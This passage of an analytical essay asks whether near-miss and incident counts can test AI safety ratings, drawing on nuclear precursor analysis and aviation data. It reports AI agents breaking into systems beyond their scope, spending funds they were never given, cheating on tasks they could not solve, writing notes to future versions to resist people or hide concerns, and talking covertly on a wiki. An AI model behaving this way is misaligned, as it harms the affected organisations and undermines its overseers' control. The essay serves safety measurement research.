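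Small events predict better when the path from cause to harm is short. At the Idaho National Laboratory, employees watch one another work and record safe and risky behaviour. *Comparing Safe vs. At-Risk Behavioral Data to Predict Accidents* (Joe, 2010) used 28,364 of these observations to test whether one month's behaviour predicted the next month's injuries. When more people went without cut-resistant gloves, more people cut themselves the following month. Falls were harder to predict. Unsuitable shoes and unsafe walking routes were not reliable predictors, and the best predictor was the number of falls the month before.

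Joe had only 18 months of data and chose behaviours with an obvious connection to the injury, so even the result for gloves needs to be replicated. The study supports monitoring glove use to prevent cuts, but cuts are small events, so it is no evidence that glove use predicts large ones such as explosions.

### Airlines with more incidents did not have more deaths

Commercial aviation looks like a better place to test whether small events predict disasters, since airlines make millions of flights and report both. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang did so for the major US airlines in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). They compared each airline's rate of non-fatal events from January 1990 to March 1996 with its passengers' risk of death, which they defined as

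*Q* = *V*/*N*,

where *N* is the number of flights and *V* is the sum, over all flights, of the share of passengers killed. A crash that kills everyone adds 1 to *V*, and one that kills a fifth of the passengers adds 0.2. *Q* is then the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it.

| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
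| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

All four correlations are negative, so airlines with more non-fatal events had a lower risk of passenger deaths. Removing trivial events, such as bumps at the gate, makes the correlations more negative, although one would expect the opposite, as Barnett (1997) had already pointed out in *Up Where We Belong?*. Similarly, between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled on the main US domestic airlines, while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

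More thorough reporting could explain some of that doubling, but it is a poor explanation for the correlation of −0.34, because an airline can't easily hide a serious accident. Chance is a more likely explanation. If the comparison covered about ten airlines, that result would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.80 to 0.37.

Barnett and Wang's other results also suggest that chance played a large part. The biggest domestic airlines had 15 fatal accidents between 1987 and 1996, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. USAir's risk of death was about five times that of the others in that decade, but about a fifth of theirs in the decade before. If the airlines were equally safe, no indicator could have predicted which of them would have the deaths. Barnett and Wang conclude that data on non-fatal events do not help to measure current safety.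 That goes a little too far, since their test would probably have missed a useful indicator, but the test gives no support for ranking airlines by incidents.

Grading on fatal accidents alone doesn't solve the problem either. In 1997, the Air Travelers Association scored airlines by starting at 100 and subtracting 10,000 times the number of fatal accidents per thousand departures. A small airline with 200,000 departures and no fatal accidents got 100, an A. One accident that killed a single passenger would lower its score to 50, an F.

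These studies leave the second link, from small events to catastrophes, close to unsupported when the small events are a simple count.

### Precursor analysis

Instead of counting near misses, engineers can estimate how close each one came to disaster. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has done this since shortly after the Three Mile Island accident. A review group had recommended such analysis the year before the accident. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method, which has four main steps:

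1. Analysts take an event from the reports that plant operators must file, such as a reactor that lost its outside power supply.
2. They work out which safeguards had failed and which remained. In a computer model of that particular plant, they mark the failed equipment as failed and leave everything else with its usual chance of failing.
3. They compute the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor core, allowing for repairs or other measures that the crew could have taken.
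4. Another analyst checks the work. If the chance is at least 1 in a million, the event usually counts as a precursor, and the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

Some problems, such as a broken pump, come to light before the equipment is needed. In those cases, the analysts compute how much the failure raised the chance of core damage while the equipment was out of order.

For a simplified example, suppose a plant loses outside power and two backup generators remain. Each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the core will be damaged if both do. If the failures are independent, the chance of core damage is

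0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that 5% of generator failures come from a cause that disables both generators, such as contaminated fuel. The shared cause strikes with a chance of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. Each generator also fails on its own with a chance of 0.0095, so the total is about

0.0005 + 0.0095² ≈ 0.0006, or 1 in 1,700.

This is six times the first answer, although each generator is as reliable as before. A third generator using the same fuel would barely help, because the shared cause alone keeps the chance of core damage at 1 in 2,000. Multiplying the probabilities as if the failures were independent would give 1 in a million. Butler and Finelli's programs that fail together pose the same problem, and overlooking a shared cause is the easiest way to get a precursor analysis badly wrong.

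Two losses of outside power show how much the risk from events of the same type can differ. At the South Texas plant in July 2024, the generators started as they should, and the NRC put the chance of core damage at 1 in 250,000. At Catawba in South Carolina in February 1996, a transformer shorted out during a storm. Both generators started, but a breaker failed to close, leaving one set of safety equipment without power until operators closed the breaker 2 hours and 25 minutes later. The NRC put the chance of core damage at 1 in 500. By these estimates, the Catawba event was 500 times as likely to lead to core damage, a difference that a simple count of events would miss.

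Minor faults can also become dangerous by overlapping. In one of the NRC's examples, a generator fails its monthly test, and engineers realise that it could have been out of order since the last test. The other generator was down for planned maintenance for five days of that month, so the plant may have had no working backup during that time. Analysts look for such overlaps by comparing reports from the same plant, but they can miss some because operators don't usually have to report the failure of one unit when another can do the same job.

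The method can also find serious danger when no accident is under way. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found cracks and other damage in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC combined this damage with faults discovered on other dates, such as a drain that debris could have blocked during an emergency, and estimated a 1 in 170 chance of core damage.

Even after this much analysis, the number of precursors is a poor guide to risk. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the others, so a plant with five precursors could be much safer than a plant with one.

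The count also depends on technical rules. Initial screening removed 141 of the 165 event reports in 2024, and the NRC counted ten precursors for the year. One generator fault at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania counts as two precursors because it affected two reactors. A transformer fire at Waterford in Louisiana doesn't count, although the NRC put its chance of core damage at 6 in a million, higher than the 4 in a million for South Texas. The threshold for events that shut down a reactor varies between plants, and Waterford's is 18 in a million.

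A simple count of near misses fails the hardest of Prentice's criteria whenever some companies are better than others at stopping small events from growing. Weighting each near miss by its chance of becoming a catastrophe deals with this problem, but the weights come from a model, and precursor analysis does not test whether the model is right. The NRC's plant models did not all include earthquakes until the end of 2017, and most still leave out fires and floods inside the plant, which analysts must judge separately. The absence of US meltdowns since Three Mile Island is consistent with the low estimates of meltdown risk, but it would also be consistent with estimates several times higher.

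AI developers could borrow the first two steps immediately. If staff caught the thief with the stolen password before the thief reached the model weights, the developer could list the remaining safeguards, such as a limit on outgoing data and a rule that two people must approve access. Estimating how often those safeguards would fail is much harder. Nuclear engineers know roughly how often diesel generators fail to start because operators test them every month, whereas a thief looks for the weakest safeguard and can try again. If one administrator's account can switch off both the limit and the approval rule, the two safeguards share a cause of failure, and multiplying their failure rates wouldn't give the probability that both fail. Staged break-ins could reveal such a weakness even if they couldn't produce a reliable probability.

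### When the safer company looks worse

All of this assumes that someone notices the near miss and reports it. Suppose two AI developers each have 100 near misses in a year. The first has good monitoring and an open culture, so it detects and reports 80. The second detects 20 and reports half of them, or 10. A rater who counts reports would conclude that the first developer is eight times as dangerous, even though both had the same number of near misses and the first is much better placed to learn from them.

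This is reporting bias, and in its simplest form

reported events = actual events × share detected × share disclosed.

A rater sees only the reported count. If the first developer cut its near misses from 100 to 20, it would still report 16, more than the second developer's 10. If the second developer halved its near misses to 50 and matched the first one's monitoring and disclosure, its reported count would rise from 10 to 40, making it look more dangerous even though it had become safer. A rating that deducts points for reported incidents would punish this improvement, and the easiest way to recover the points would be to stop looking for near misses.

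A legal duty to report reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The NRC must tell Congress about the most significant events involving nuclear materials, including medical events. No one immediately notified NRC staff of an event at a Massachusetts imaging company in the 2024 fiscal year, and no one recognized that it might belong in the report to Congress until January 2026.

Safety consultants sometimes treat a low count of near misses as a good sign and sometimes as a bad one. Eccles and colleagues say that near misses should fall as a plant fixes its underlying problems, but they also list "minimal reporting of near misses" as a symptom of poor safety culture. Both can be true, so a low count is hard to interpret. A plant with three reports may have had few near misses, or its staff may be afraid to report them.

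One remedy is to count only events that a company can't hide. Elliott and colleagues set their $100,000 threshold partly because they suspected that sites reported smaller losses inconsistently. For AI developers, the equivalent might be an attack by a company's agents on somebody else's computers, since the victim can report it too. But such events are rare. Only about 5% of the chemical sites had a major accident in five years, and at that rate nine AI developers would together have about one every ten years.

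Another approach is to measure detection separately and correct for it. Suppose testers secretly stage 20 break-ins at each developer. The first catches 16 and the second catches 2, for detection rates of 80% and 10%. If both developers disclose everything they detect, and the first reports 80 real intrusions and the second 10, dividing by the detection rate gives an estimate of 100 for each. This removes the bias but leaves the estimates uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 85 to 140 intrusions for the first developer and about 30 to 800 for the second, whose detection rate is hard to estimate from 2 catches in 20 attempts. The correction also assumes that real intruders are as easy to catch as the testers. Even so, the staged break-ins would show directly that the second developer misses most intruders, which a rater should care about more than the corrected count.

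A company can also get more honest reports by protecting the people who make them. US pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a fine or suspension. This works because reporting doesn't harm the people who report, so it is difficult to combine with a rating. If an insurer raises a developer's premium after 80 honest reports, the developer's managers will want fewer reports next year, whatever they have promised their staff. A rater could avoid this by leaving the number of reports out of the score and giving credit for a working reporting system, including whether the developer fixes the problems its staff report.

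### What makes a near miss good evidence

A near miss is good evidence about catastrophe if it could have led to one. A useful test is to ask which further failures would have turned the event into a disaster. For a train that passes a red signal, one other train in the wrong place may be enough. For a worker who slips in a refinery canteen, no plausible series of failures ends in an explosion. Some industries already sort events this way. Oil and gas producers publish accounts of their "high potential" events separately in IOGP's *Safety performance indicators* (2026). But the companies decide which events belong there, so this kind of list can also suffer from reporting bias.

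The rater also needs to know the exposure, meaning how many chances there were for something to go wrong. If one developer has 40 near misses in 10 million agent tasks and another has 10 in 1 million, the second has fewer near misses but two and a half times the rate. Some tasks are also more dangerous than others. An agent that edits text on an isolated machine is like the poultry plant, and one with passwords and internet access is more like the refinery. Dividing by the number of tasks without separating these two kinds would repeat the mistake that made injuries look protective in the chemical data.

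Finally, detection and disclosure must be comparable between the companies, or the rater must have measured the differences. Comparisons within one company are easier if its monitoring stays the same. In that case, if a developer's agents do similar work but break out of their permitted tasks half as often as last year, the developer has probably reduced that risk, unless it has trained the agents to avoid the monitor.

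Good near-miss data on one path to harm are no evidence about another. A developer could have an excellent record of catching intruders and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The developer might be unable to see any near misses from that kind of misuse, particularly if the person runs a copy of the model on a private computer.

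## The AI incident record: can it test the ratings?

In 2026, AI developers disclosed enough near misses to try checking safety ratings against them. Most of these near misses involved agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software.

OpenAI keeps a public page of such cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 by 16 October, most from May or June. All are examples of misalignment, in which a model ignored its instructions or did something its developer had not authorised and would not have wanted. One agent got past the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Another model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned".

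The cases vary a lot in seriousness. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes an earlier batch of six. In one, a model wrote notes during training telling its future self not to be subservient to people, which happened 27 times. In another, a model uploaded its own file to the web so that it could cite it as a source. That is dishonest, but it is hard to think of what else could go wrong to turn it into a catastrophe. Fewer further failures would be needed for a catastrophe if an agent broke into other people's computers.

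In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

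Anthropic published its own report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, on 30 July. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), Anthropic's models had reached real companies, which the test environment was meant to prevent. One model stopped its attack after identifying the computer it had broken into as unrelated to its task.

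### How long developers took to notice and report

Raters can use these cases to measure how quickly a developer responds, which they could previously score only from written plans. The Medicare breach is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian time.

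| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Agency staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

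OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell the agency, which it did by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. The last nine days were the government's delay, so they should not count in a rating of OpenAI.

Detection or disclosure was similarly slow in other cases. OpenAI did not discover the 26 June cryptocurrency payment until September, at least 67 days later. In September, Anthropic disclosed an incident from January in which a model had been unable to abort its task. Bouke gives only the months of the incident and its disclosure, so it is unclear how soon the company noticed it.

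In at least one case, OpenAI knew about an incident and decided not to publish it. Its agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki about coding, which they used as a message board. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI explained that the incident was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already (quoted in Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*).

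A rater who used average detection time as an intermediate outcome could easily score a company that searches its old records below one that never does. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during such a search, which covered records of billions of agent runs. Suppose a developer has ten incidents, and its live monitoring catches two of them in one day. Its average detection time is one day. If it then searches its old records and finds the other eight after 60 days, the average rises to 48 days, even though the developer now knows about all ten.

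The time from detection to notification is a fairer measure, since it starts only once the company knows about the incident. For the Medicare breach, it was about four weeks. But this measure depends on companies giving honest dates, and it leaves out incidents they never report.

### Why a count needs the number of attempts

A count of incidents mixes up how often agents try to do something forbidden with how often they succeed. Bouke proposes a model that separates the two. In this model, an agent makes a series of attempts at a task. Each attempt can end the run in one of three ways: the agent completes the task as authorised, stops safely (for example, by telling a person that the task is impossible), or causes an effect outside its permitted scope. Otherwise the agent carries on, up to a fixed limit. The chance of an out-of-scope effect at any one attempt is

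*e* = *a* × *b*,

where *a* is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope and *b* is the chance that its environment lets such an attempt succeed. Training and instructions mostly affect *a*. Isolation from the internet and careful handling of passwords mostly affect *b*. The two are not fully independent, since an agent that keeps finding doors open may try more of them.

Two experiments that Bouke cites show why the distinction between attempts and successes matters. In one, a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and succeeded in 41%. In the other, a model attempted them in 23 of 25 runs (92%) and succeeded in 3 (12%). Judged by successes alone, the second model looks more than three times as safe, yet it tried at least as often. In an environment as permissive as the first model's, where about half of the runs with an attempt ended in success, it would have succeeded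 in about 46% of runs. This is only a rough comparison because the experiments used different tasks.

The number of attempts matters just as much. Let *s* be the chance at each attempt that the agent completes its task properly, and suppose for now that it never stops voluntarily. The chance of an out-of-scope effect within *K* attempts is then

*e*/(*e* + *s*) × [1 − (1 − *e* − *s*)ᴷ].

In Bouke's example, an agent with *e* = *s* = 0.01 has a 9.2% chance of an out-of-scope effect within ten attempts, and one with *e* = *s* = 0.10 has a 44.6% chance. But if the first agent gets 100 attempts, its chance rises to 43%. A reader who doesn't know the number of attempts therefore can't tell which agent a published rate of "about 44%" describes, although one is ten times as dangerous per attempt.

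Impossible tasks raise the risk because the agent can never finish properly, so it will eventually cause an out-of-scope effect unless it gives up or someone stops it. If *e* is 0.01 and the chance of giving up at each attempt is 0.09, the long-run chance of an out-of-scope effect is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09), or 10%. Without the option of giving up, it is 100%. One benchmark gave GPT-5 coding tasks that it could not solve honestly, and the model cheated on 54% of them. When the testers let it flag a task for a person instead, it cheated on 9%. Bouke points out that this option may also have made the model less inclined to cheat in the first place, so giving up may not explain the whole drop.

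Impossible tasks also seem to have played a large part in the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 OpenAI agents took part. The agents were working on a set of 898 test tasks, of which no model had ever solved 198. They shared notes on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

(0.93/198) / (0.07/700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up on the board as a solved one. A developer that gives its agents many impossible tasks will probably have more incidents than one that doesn't, even if both use the same model. This ratio concerns forbidden communication, and the attack itself might have a different one.

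### What the published record leaves out

Bouke also audited 22 incidents and 102 evaluations (tests of how agents behave) from January 2025 to September 2026 to check whether anyone publishes the information the model needs. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the environment let the agent affect things outside its permitted scope, and the other two were experiments that researchers had confined to a sandbox. In 19, the agent had open internet access from an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

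Developers have much more reason to report a forbidden attempt that succeeds than one a firewall blocks, so the blocked attempts are mostly missing. The 20 successes in 22 reported attempts therefore don't show how often environments let such attempts through, and for this reason Bouke says that *b* can't be estimated from these reports. The figure of 19 is more useful because it points to a specific weakness that several developers share and could fix.

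Agents also behaved differently once they reached a boundary. In 13 cases, the agent carried on instead of stopping or asking for help. Google's Gemini broke into real systems three times during one evaluation, but stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real. Five reports contain no mention of stopping.

Evaluations should be more informative than incident reports, because researchers control the conditions. But of the 102 in the audit, only 20 recorded both safe stopping and a violation as separate outcomes. Seventy-nine did not distinguish agents that ran out of attempts from agents that failed. Only 23 distinguished a blocked attempt from a successful one, and 12 of those did so only partly. Researchers counted attempts in 17 units, from a single tool use to a minute of running time. No evaluation recorded every field the model requires. The closest, a study of 840 runs,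 logged blocked and successful attempts but didn't record whether agents chose to stop.

Bouke designed the model and then audited other people's work for the information the model needs, so low marks are not very surprising. Some of the coding was also difficult. When a second person independently judged whether the task in each incident had been possible within the rules, the two agreed on only 55% of the 22 cases, mostly because one inferred an answer from a report that the other thought didn't give one. Bouke's main counts are more reliable, because even if every unclear answer were resolved in the evaluations' favour, none of the evaluations would have all the required fields.

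### Comparing ratings with incidents

The obvious test is to compare the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index with the incidents. The table groups Bouke's cases by developer and shows each company's information-sharing grade from the index. It leaves out one incident at a company the index doesn't rate, and six that involve several developers, experiments by outsiders or no clearly identified developer.

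| Company | Overall score, July 2026 | Information sharing | Incidents in Bouke's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | 5 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B- | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B- | 1 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | 0 |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D- | 0 |

Companies with better ratings had more incidents. The rank correlation is 0.89, and with nine companies about 0.7 is enough for statistical significance. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that an insurer should give the discount to Mistral, because the index gives safer companies worse ratings.

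Reporting bias is a much better explanation. The four companies with incidents in the table also have the four best grades for information sharing. The index gives credit for disclosure, so a company that starts to publish its incidents should have a higher rating and more recorded incidents even if its safety doesn't change. Five companies have no incidents in the table, which could mean that none occurred, that nobody looked for them, or that nobody reported them. Leaving these companies out doesn't help, because only four remain, and even a perfect match between their ratings and incidents would arise by chance about 8% of the time, counting matches in either direction.

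The order among the companies that do disclose incidents differs between counts. The collection in *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public sources, found with the help of an AI model. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. In Bouke's audit, however, Anthropic has fewer incidents than OpenAI. The collection included only events described in enough detail to assess, and Anthropic's system cards describe individual events in more detail.

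A shared test with the same observers removes only some of this bias. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents on simulated networks, it identified 19 events in which the agents went beyond what it had authorised. OpenAI reported that two involved its own model and 17 involved another lab's models. Whether OpenAI's model had the lower rate depends on how many runs each lab's models did. If the other lab's models did nine times as many, their rate was slightly lower than OpenAI's. Bouke counts all 19 events as one incident, so totals can also vary greatly with the definition of an incident.

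### Which indicators should have given a warning?

A more modest exercise is to check, for a few incidents, whether the ratings had highlighted the weakness beforehand. The index suits this because its evidence ended on 3 June, before the Medicare breach and most of the other disclosures.

The most relevant indicator for the Medicare breach is internal monitoring and control, which is part of the existential safety domain, where OpenAI got a D+. The institute also recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using models internally "before broad internal use rather than after". This was a good warning, because the agent in Australia was an internal model without the usual safeguards. But it had little effect on the grade. If reviewers weighted the indicators in each domain equally, internal monitoring would make up about 4% of the overall score.

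The ratings did less well on the slow notification, which is a separate weakness. Both SaferAI and the index had looked at OpenAI's written incident procedures, but neither gave readers reason to expect that the company would take four weeks to tell a foreign government about a breach its security team had already documented. A rater could have tested this with a drill in which OpenAI had to contact an affected government agency.

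In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort a task during an evaluation at Anthropic, but the command didn't work because of a configuration mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times. Testing the command once would have revealed the fault, just as a test would have revealed the outdated phone number in the incident-response plan. Anthropic had the best overall score in the index, but none of the 37 indicators is specifically about whether an agent can stop a task itself.

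The UK test points to a gap in how the index treats testing. OpenAI scored highest in the risk assessment domain, which rewards thorough testing. But for the UK test, AISI turned off the model's cyber safeguards to measure its underlying ability, and gave the agents live internet access so that they could work like real attackers. Twelve of Bouke's 22 incidents happened during evaluations. Thorough testing is valuable but also creates opportunities for accidents, so the index should measure how well a developer isolates its tests as well as how many it runs.

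Matching incidents to indicators in hindsight is weaker evidence than it looks. If each of the 37 indicators independently had a 1 in 10 chance of seeming relevant to an incident, at least one would seem relevant 98% of the time. The exercise also doesn't compare companies. OpenAI's weak monitoring grade would be better evidence if companies with stronger monitoring had avoided similar breaches, but Anthropic also got a D+ in that domain and no company did better. These cases therefore can't validate the existing indicators, though they can suggest new ones.

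### What developers must report

Existing laws would not produce the missing data, because they concentrate on harm that has already happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an incident. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", such as deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This definition doesn't include near misses. Reports are due within 2 days for infrastructure disruption, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise.

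California's SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
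- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception

New York's RAISE Act adopts the same definition. An earlier version set thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Only the fourth clause, on deception, can cover a near miss. Under the first clause, if the thief with the stolen password copied a developer's best model, the theft would not count until someone got hurt. The Medicare breach doesn't seem to fit any of the four clauses. Even if it did, a 15-day deadline counted from when OpenAI's security team documented the breach would have passed two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. The notes in which an OpenAI model told its future self not to mention a possible concern come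 closer to the fourth clause, but the developer will usually be the first to decide whether they materially increased catastrophic risk.

Australia plans to go further. According to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), the government has accepted recommendations to make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and intends to introduce a bill in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. A duty to report misaligned behaviour could cover near misses, depending on how the bill defines the term.

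The same recommendations include a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. There is a good case for such an offence, but it may make a company's lawyers worry about what its own monitoring will find. Penalties for failing to report cause less of this problem, provided the regulator has another way of learning about incidents.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Sidhu and colleagues also found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although high-risk industries have long had such systems.

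### Weighting events by how far they could have gone

Even with better reporting, a rater would still be adding up incidents as different in severity as fake citations and break-ins. Precursor analysis solves this problem for nuclear plants by weighting each event by its chance of leading to core damage. SaferAI proposed a related method for AI in December 2025. Its quantitative risk modelling divides a harmful scenario into steps and estimates how likely each one is and how much AI changes it. The method is meant to estimate the risk from a model, but the same breakdown could also be used to weight past incidents.

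For the Medicare breach, an analyst would list the conditions for serious harm, such as the agent having a route from the statistics server to more important systems, a reason to follow it, and enough time before anyone noticed. The agent could read program files and create a small test file on the server, so some barriers had already failed. Only the Australian government is likely to know whether there was a route to patient records. The nuclear regulator has a model of every plant, but AI agents cause incidents on other people's computers, so a rater would need information from the victim as well as the developer.

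With so little data, the weights would be very uncertain. Suppose one developer has a single serious incident, with a chance of escalating to catastrophe between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Another has 20 smaller incidents, each with a chance between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000. The first developer's total is between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the second's is between 0.00002 and 0.002. These ranges overlap so much that the rater can't tell which developer came closer to catastrophe. There isn't yet enough experience with frontier AI to narrow them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the use of established hazard and risk analysis in this field as still comparatively limited.

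For now, sorting incidents into a few fixed severity levels would be more honest than giving them precise weights. OpenAI already labels some of its cases "critical", including two of the four it added in mid-October. The levels would have to follow the same written rules at every company, and someone other than the developer should assign them.

### A fair forward test

A fair test would fix the forecasts before the events and count the same things everywhere. It could run as follows:

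1. On a set date, say 31 January 2027, each rater publishes the scores it wants to test and states what they predict, for example that developers with higher scores will have fewer out-of-scope effects per million attempts. Nobody may change the scores afterwards.
2. Every developer records each action that an agent directs at a system outside its permitted scope, whether or not the environment blocks it. An attempt is one use of a tool. If many agents act together, that is one event, with the number of agents noted.
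3. Developers report how many attempts their agents made, separating tasks with internet access from isolated ones and impossible tasks from possible ones.
4. Outside testers stage some incidents at each developer to measure what share it detects and how long it takes to report them.
5. Counting stops on 31 January 2028, and analysts publish the result by the end of April, whatever it is.

The second rule settles whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question. For example, the 27 notes that OpenAI's model wrote all come from one published case. The fourth rule is necessary because developers' own monitoring misses many incidents. In one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of incidents in cloud services for generative AI.

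The table shows what such records would add for two invented developers that had ten incidents each.

| Tasks with internet access | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Out-of-scope attempts | 500 | 100 |
| Out-of-scope effects | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that the agent tries (*a*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Chance that the environment lets it succeed (*b*) | 2% | 10% |
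| Chance of an effect per attempt (*e*) | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

Developer Y's rate is ten times as high because its agents try twice as often and its environments are five times as permissive, so it should probably work on isolation first. Current incident reports would show a rater only that each developer had ten incidents.

The scores should also have to predict incidents better than simple alternatives, such as a forecast based on each developer's incident rate in the previous year. A rating that doesn't may be useful for other purposes, but an insurer wouldn't need to pay for it.

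One year of this test could not validate a rating. With nine companies, the true correlation would have to be around 0.8 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it, far stronger than any correlation in the nuclear or hospital studies. More years would help less than expected, because they would mostly involve the same nine companies. A strongly negative result would still be valuable, because differences in disclosure could no longer explain it.

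The data would be much better for testing individual practices within a company. Suppose a developer starts to isolate its tests properly on a known date, and its rate of out-of-scope effects falls from 2 to 1 per 100,000 attempts. By the earlier formula for comparing two rates, it would need about 2.4 million attempts on each side of the change for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if agents influence one another, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's security team searched billions of runs to find the Medicare breach, so the largest developers should have enough data. If isolation lowered the rate at several of them, raters would have a good reason to give points for it, at least as protection against this kind of incident.

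Developers that publish almost nothing would probably decline to take part. The analysts should then list those developers' scores as untested, not record the developers as having had no incidents.

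## Accident investigations: how good scores came to hide danger

Goodhart's law comes from the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. A year later, the American psychologist Donald Campbell added that using a measure for control also distorts the activity being measured (Campbell's law). For example, a school whose funding depends on test results may stop teaching what the test doesn't cover.

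Suppose real differences in safety account for 64% of the variation in developers' scores, so the correlation between score and safety is 0.8. If an insurance discount then leads some developers to work much harder on their scores than others do, that share might fall to 25% and the correlation to 0.5, even though no developer has become less safe.

Accident investigations are good evidence of how scores lose their meaning, because investigators can interview staff and read internal emails, but they don't reliably show how often this happens, because almost nobody investigates a site with good scores and no accident. Suppose 800 of 1,000 factories have good safety scores and a 1% yearly risk of a major accident, and the other 200 have bad scores and a 3% risk. On average, factories with good scores will have 8 accidents a year and the others will have 6. Most investigations will therefore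 describe a factory with a good score, even though the scores are a useful guide to risk.

### Texas City: an accurate measure of the wrong hazard

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a 170-foot tower after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid stood at 158 feet, but the control system showed 7.9 feet. The tower overflowed, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and the vapour cloud it formed exploded. Fifteen people died, all in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the vent system. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates industrial chemical accidents, published its report in 2007.

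BP judged safety at the refinery largely by how often workers got hurt. In July 2004, the refinery's managers told a visiting BP executive that their injury rate was the "best ever". BP counted a death as one injury in this rate, the same as a cut that needed stitches. Three people died at the refinery in 2004, and its bonuses still went up. BP's senior safety manager for refining told investigators that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far in 2005 "may be the best ever".

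The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), which BP set up under former Secretary of State James Baker, examined how the company managed process safety, meaning the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions. It concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which gave the company "a false sense of confidence". The panel accepted that BP had made real progress in preventing everyday accidents such as falls. The injury rate was therefore a mostly accurate measure of everyday safety, but it had little to do with the risk that a tower would overflow. The refinery's own plan for 2005 also warned that staff were not reporting every incident.

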